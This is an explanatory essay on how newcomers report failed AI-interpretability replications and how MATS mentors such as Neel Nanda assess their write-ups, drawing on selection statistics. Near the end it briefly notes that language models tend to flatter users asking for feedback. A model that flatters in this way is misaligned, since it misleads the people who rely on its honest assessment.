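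A student's own choices can make a replication fail. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) make this argument about psychology in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*. They also think a failed replication helps a researcher's career more than a successful one, because it overturns something people believed and attracts more attention. A student who can choose among layers, strengths, prompts and judges can easily find a combination that shows no effect. She should therefore publish a claim of failure only if she fixed those choices in advance, or if the effect is missing across the whole reasonable range of choices.

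For a first project, a sensible minimum before reporting a failed replication is to use the original model and data, get a positive control to pass, test enough prompts to rule out the published number, and have a second person run the code. The researcher should also give the authors a fair chance to reply. If she used a different model, her title should name it and say only that she did not find the effect in that model.

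FORRT's *Communicating and Publishing*, a chapter of a guide to replication, recommends linking to the plan and the analysis script, and sharing data and materials under an open licence where possible. It also recommends careful wording, since a failed replication can harm the original authors' reputation. In her case, "we obtained 45 formal replies at the published strength and 80 at twice that strength" is fairer to them and more useful to the next person who tries than "the result does not replicate".

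## How mentors judge what a newcomer learned

The student who gave up on the formality paper has a count of 45 instead of the published 80, a list of causes she ruled out, and a page or two of text. A mentor deciding whether to take her on did not watch her work, and a coding agent may have written her code, so the mentor has to judge her mostly by her write-up and how she answers questions about it.

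### Nanda's admissions task

The best-documented example is the task Nanda sets for people who want him as their mentor at MATS. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. General study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. They then send him a write-up of what they learned, with an executive summary on which they can spend two more hours. About 32 applicants enter a paid five-week online trial, which consists of three part-time weeks of preparation and a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight are then chosen for a 12-week in-person programme, largely based on their work in the sprint.

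Those were the terms in August 2025. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the next round that November, with the same five-week trial and the same numbers. Nanda has since opened a round for MATS 12.0, two cohorts later.

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. In it, the applicant finds a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains that evidence clearly. Nanda values clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste (choosing interesting problems and making good decisions). Applicants can use AI for code and text, but he holds them responsible for the quality and rejects documents that read like careless AI output. He also accepts work they did earlier, but holds it to a higher standard.

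He does not require experience. In one 2025 cohort, five of his eight fellows had done hardly any interpretability before.

### A successful application

*My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application* reproduces a successful application from December 2025 and the log the applicant kept. An SAE sometimes splits one concept between two features, and the applicant used influence functions to investigate whether particular training documents cause this. Influence functions estimate how much a measurement would change if a given document had been given more weight in training.

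For each of 20 features, the applicant compared the 200 most influential of 10,000 documents with the 200 that activated the feature most. On average, the two sets shared roughly 128 documents (a Jaccard similarity of 0.468), while two random sets would share about four. But the applicant told readers to be very sceptical of this result. The method uses the top-activating documents to decide what to measure, so some of the overlap came from the method itself.

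The applicant also compared documents that push two features together with documents that pull them apart, and found no evidence that they differ in how often both features are active. This null result appears only in the body of the application, while the executive summary gives a few examples that fit the hypothesis. The summary and the body are also inconsistent about whether a positive score means that a document pushes features together or pulls them apart. The applicant later regretted leaving too little time for the write-up.

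So an application can succeed with a null result in it, and with visible flaws. One example can't show what persuaded Nanda.

### What this means for a replication

Applicants choose their own problem, so they could submit a replication. But a bare match would be unlikely to teach Nanda anything, because he would have expected it. Suppose a mentor is 80% sure that the formality paper's claim is true. If the student's result has a probability *a* when the claim is true and *b* when it is false, the mentor's new confidence should be

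0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b).

The values of *a* and *b* below are invented but plausible.

| What the student reports | *a* | *b* | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' code gives 80 again | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| The best of 20 settings shows a small rise | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| No effect, and no positive control | 45% | 95% | 65% |
| No effect, and the positive control passed | 10% | 90% | 31% |
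| The effect survives a test of the main rival explanation | 90% | 10% | 97% |

The rerun hardly changes the mentor's mind because a biased judging model would give 80 again. The small rise could be luck from picking the best of 20 settings. A negative result with a working positive control is far more informative than either.

A well-tested positive result can be just as valuable as a negative one. The negative result moves the mentor further here only because the mentor started out believing the claim. If the mentor had started at 50%, the last two results would move them equally far, to 10% and 90%.

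In March 2025, Nanda and his colleagues published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced in the title that they were giving SAE research a lower priority.

Reproducing a number is still useful as a check. The successful applicant matched Neuronpedia's published similarity scores exactly before building on them, and reported the match in one sentence. A student with 12 hours who starts from a replication should do much the same. She can spend the first two or three hours rerunning existing code, give the match one line in the write-up, and spend the rest on a question whose answer the mentor doesn't know.

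### How other mentors and programmes judge

Most MATS mentors choose from applicants the programme has already screened. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the empirical track then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Mentors then review applications, often with their own interviews and work tests.

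MATS (2026) published an analysis of how it chose its summer 2026 fellows. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the mentors, and about 120 received offers. On the empirical track, language models graded each applicant's materials, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS based half of the technical grade on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on maths. It multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A replication that moved someone from "distant" to "neighbouring" would make their research grade count for 42% more, though one short project may not be enough for that.

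MATS chose these weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would have best predicted which applicants mentors ranked: 57% for research skills, 23% for maths, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and 0% for machine-learning engineering. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, maths and research skills were also the strongest predictors for interpretability mentors, although these mentors ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants and the figures exclude Nanda. Both analyses show which applicants mentors chose, and those choices may have been poor.

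The research-taste test asks applicants to evaluate a fictional research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 applicants' results with mentors' decisions. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. But in random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant would have the higher test score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS flagged another 24 applicants for misusing AI. They scored as well as the top tier on average, but mentors ranked only three of them.

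Individual mentors want different things. Nanda sees his main contribution as lending fellows his research taste, for example by choosing a good problem or noticing a dead end. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him, highly values fast execution. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. Conmy interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on, so two mentors with different priorities may judge the same two weeks of work. A clean replication finished in a day would probably impress Conmy more than Nanda.

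*Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* draws on interviews with seven MATS mentors from the 2022 cohorts about what they looked for. One answer was the ability to explain concisely what you have done and where you are stuck. A commenter who had supervised machine-learning researchers for about eight years broadly agreed, and said they would almost always hire someone in the top 10% on two or three of the listed skills over someone who had a world-class olympiad result but was no better than the 70th percentile on those skills.

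Polished writing is no longer much of an advantage. In *nielsrolf's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, nielsrolf (2023) describes reviewing more than 100 applications in a week. Almost all the applicants had used Claude to polish their prose, and nielsrolf saw how little style had to do with content. Specific content is harder to fake, and other reviewers look for it too. Reviewers of the Amsterdam course's reports, for example, rejected some for offering no new insight.

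### Questions that test the lessons

A mentor can use these preferences to guide a short conversation. The table lists eight lessons a good replication should teach, with a question for each and an answer the student might give about the formality paper. The answers are invented, and nobody has tested whether the questions predict later success.

| Lesson | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
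| Some choices matter far more than others | Which choice in the paper does the result depend on? | "The strength. Doubling it took the count from 45 to 80, but moving one layer up or down changed it by less than five." |
| A test must be able to fail | What would have changed your mind? | "If random vectors had also given about 45, I would have stopped believing in a formality direction." |
| A number needs a comparison | Which baseline came closest? | "The best of 20 random vectors gave 22, and no vector gave 15." |
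| A claim can be wider than its evidence | What might a reader wrongly conclude from your number? | "That the vector controls formality. It also makes replies longer." |
| Working code can still be wrong | How do you know the code does what you think? | "I changed one activation and checked that only later layers, at that position or after it, were different." |
| Averages hide mistakes | Describe a reply that the judge got wrong. | "It called a one-line refusal formal, I think because of the word 'regrettably'." |
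| Time is limited | What would you cut if you began again? | "Five hours of trying other layers." |
| The next experiment should separate explanations | What would you do with one more day? | "Compare replies of equal length. If the effect disappears, the judge is probably just rewarding length." |

Each answer contains a detail that the student could only know from doing the work. If she says that every choice matters, or that she would explore more models with another day, she has not answered the question. Admitting that she doesn't know is a better sign than a confident guess if she can say how she would find out.

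A coding agent that has read her files could write fluent answers to all eight questions, so the mentor should ask them aloud and follow up. The mentor can also ask for predictions, such as how many replies will be formal at half the published strength. If she answers "between 20 and 35, because the effect should be smaller but still there", and 28 replies turn out to be formal, she probably understands what the strength does. One correct guess could be luck, but four or five predictions on different settings will usually show whether she understands the experiment.

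### Two accounts of the same failure

Imagine that the student wrote this summary:

> I tried to replicate a paper that claims to control formality with a steering vector. This was hard because the authors did not release their code. I built the full pipeline, then spent two days debugging it. My initial result was 45, well below the reported 80. I tested many layers and strengths, and the best setting reached 80, so the method works with enough tuning. The original result is hard to reproduce, which shows that researchers need to share their code. I learned a lot about steering vectors and would like to extend this to more models.

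From the same two days of work, she could have written this instead:

> At the published strength, the vector raises formal replies from 15 to 45 out of 100, while the paper reports 80. Twenty random vectors of the same length gave between 9 and 22, so the effect is real but smaller than reported. Doubling the strength gave 80. I had chosen that strength because it matched the paper's result, so I tried it on 100 new prompts and got 77. The paper's code may apply the vector twice, but I have not seen it. Steered replies are longer, and I have too few pairs of equal length to rule out that the judge rates longer replies as more formal. I should have checked the strength before spending five hours on layers.

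The first version isn't dishonest, since she reports the 45 and says that she tried many settings. But she treats the best setting as a success without saying how many she tried or checking it on new prompts. She then calls the paper difficult to reproduce, so it is unclear whether she thinks the result holds. She describes her work in the order she did it, and a mentor has to ask for every comparison. Her lesson from the failure is about what the authors should have done.

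In the second version, a mentor learns from the first sentence what the newcomer found and how far it is from the published number. She separates what she measured from what she suspects, and says which objection she couldn't answer. The mentor also learns that a specific mistake might explain the published 80, and that a quick look at the authors' script would settle whether it does. She hasn't solved the problem or spent her time any better than in the first version, but she can explain how she spent it.

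A mentor could still criticise the second version. It contains no example reply, and she doesn't say how often the judge agrees with her own labels. If she had read the replies on the first day, she might have noticed their length in time to collect enough pairs.

### A post-mortem without a mentor

A student working alone can do much of this in the hour that Nanda recommends spending on a review after each mini-project. She should start by writing down from memory what the claim was, what she found and what went wrong. Then she can compare this account with her log. If she remembers checking the strength early but the log lists that check last, she has found something to change.

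Next she adds up the hours by activity. After 16 hours, the successful MATS applicant estimated that without engineering problems they would have been only about five hours in, so they had spent roughly 11 hours on problems such as getting two libraries to work together and running out of memory. According to the log, by the nine-hour mark they had lost a lot of time on one question before realising they were interested in a different one.

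For each block of lost time, she should identify the quickest check that would have saved it and when she could have run it. The student in the example lost five hours trying different layers, when doubling the intervention's strength would have taken ten minutes. Her rule for the next project is to check an intervention's strength before its location. One or two such rules are enough, because she won't remember a long list.

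A mentor should judge each decision by what the newcomer knew at the time. A check that found nothing may still have been the right one to run, and a lucky guess doesn't show that the newcomer had a sound method.

In a post-mortem, the applicant concluded that the project was far too complicated and that they should have chosen a simpler one with a clearer idea of success. They also wished they had spent two hours on each of four projects and continued with the most promising. If each idea has a 30% chance of being good, and two hours are enough to tell, the chance that at least one of the four is good is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Trying all four would take eight of the 20 hours. For a replication, this would mean running the smallest example from each of four papers before choosing one.

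Finally, she needs criticism from someone else. Language models tend to flatter, so Nanda suggests telling the model that another person wrote the text and wants brutally honest feedback. She can ask for the most damaging objection and then test that objection herself. Even a friend who knows nothing about interpretability can help by reading only the summary and telling her what it claims. If the friend describes a stronger claim than her evidence supports, she should rewrite the summary.

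### How far to trust these judgements

Nanda calls his own assessments very noisy, and the MATS figures suggest that others are no better. One applicant for autumn 2026 was accepted into one stream after being rejected from the other eight. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. Even these figures are probably too high, because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same 55 to 67 people. With 55 people, seven pieces of information unrelated to the ratings would explain about 13% of the variation by chance.

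A coding test did worse. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test's scores helped predict who got in, but their correlation with mentors' later ratings was between −0.18 and 0.02. Coding skill may still matter, because only people who got in have ratings, and those who got in with a low coding score presumably had other strengths, which would hide part of any real link. The same problem affects the central score. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of just 0.05 between that score and results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic, but all 87 people who took the test had already passed earlier stages.

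The later ratings are themselves a questionable measure. Mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. If the four qualities were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. A mentor who likes a fellow may therefore rate them highly on everything.

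Two careful methods can also disagree about the same people. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the central process. Fourteen scored too low to advance, yet mentors ranked eight of those 14, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. Nanda may have ranked them himself, so this shows that his task and the central score select different people, but not which selects better researchers.

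Mentors' research interests also influence what they find informative. Because Nanda has turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks, a careful replication of an old circuit would now have to teach him more to impress him as much as it once would have. The successful applicant recommends following up on a mentor's recent projects. That may help with one mentor, but interests change, and the applicant's own project was about SAEs, which Nanda's team had made a lower priority nine months earlier.

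The biggest gap is in the evidence about what happens afterwards. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that reviewers' grades for applicants' publication records helped predict whether they published after the programme. MATS tested this on the same people it used to fit the model, and the result may show only that people who publish keep publishing. In a voluntary survey of 123 former fellows, respondents most often said MATS had helped them through connections and a stronger CV rather than new skills.

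Nobody seems to have checked whether newcomers who draw the right lessons from a first replication go on to do better research. A programme could test this with fairly little extra work by having two mentors grade each write-up separately, admitting some applicants from just below the usual cutoff, and asking researchers who haven't seen the grades to assess each participant's best work three years later. The gap between the two mentors' grades would show how much of the judgement is noise, and the later work of applicants from below the cutoff would show how many good researchers the cutoff normally excludes.
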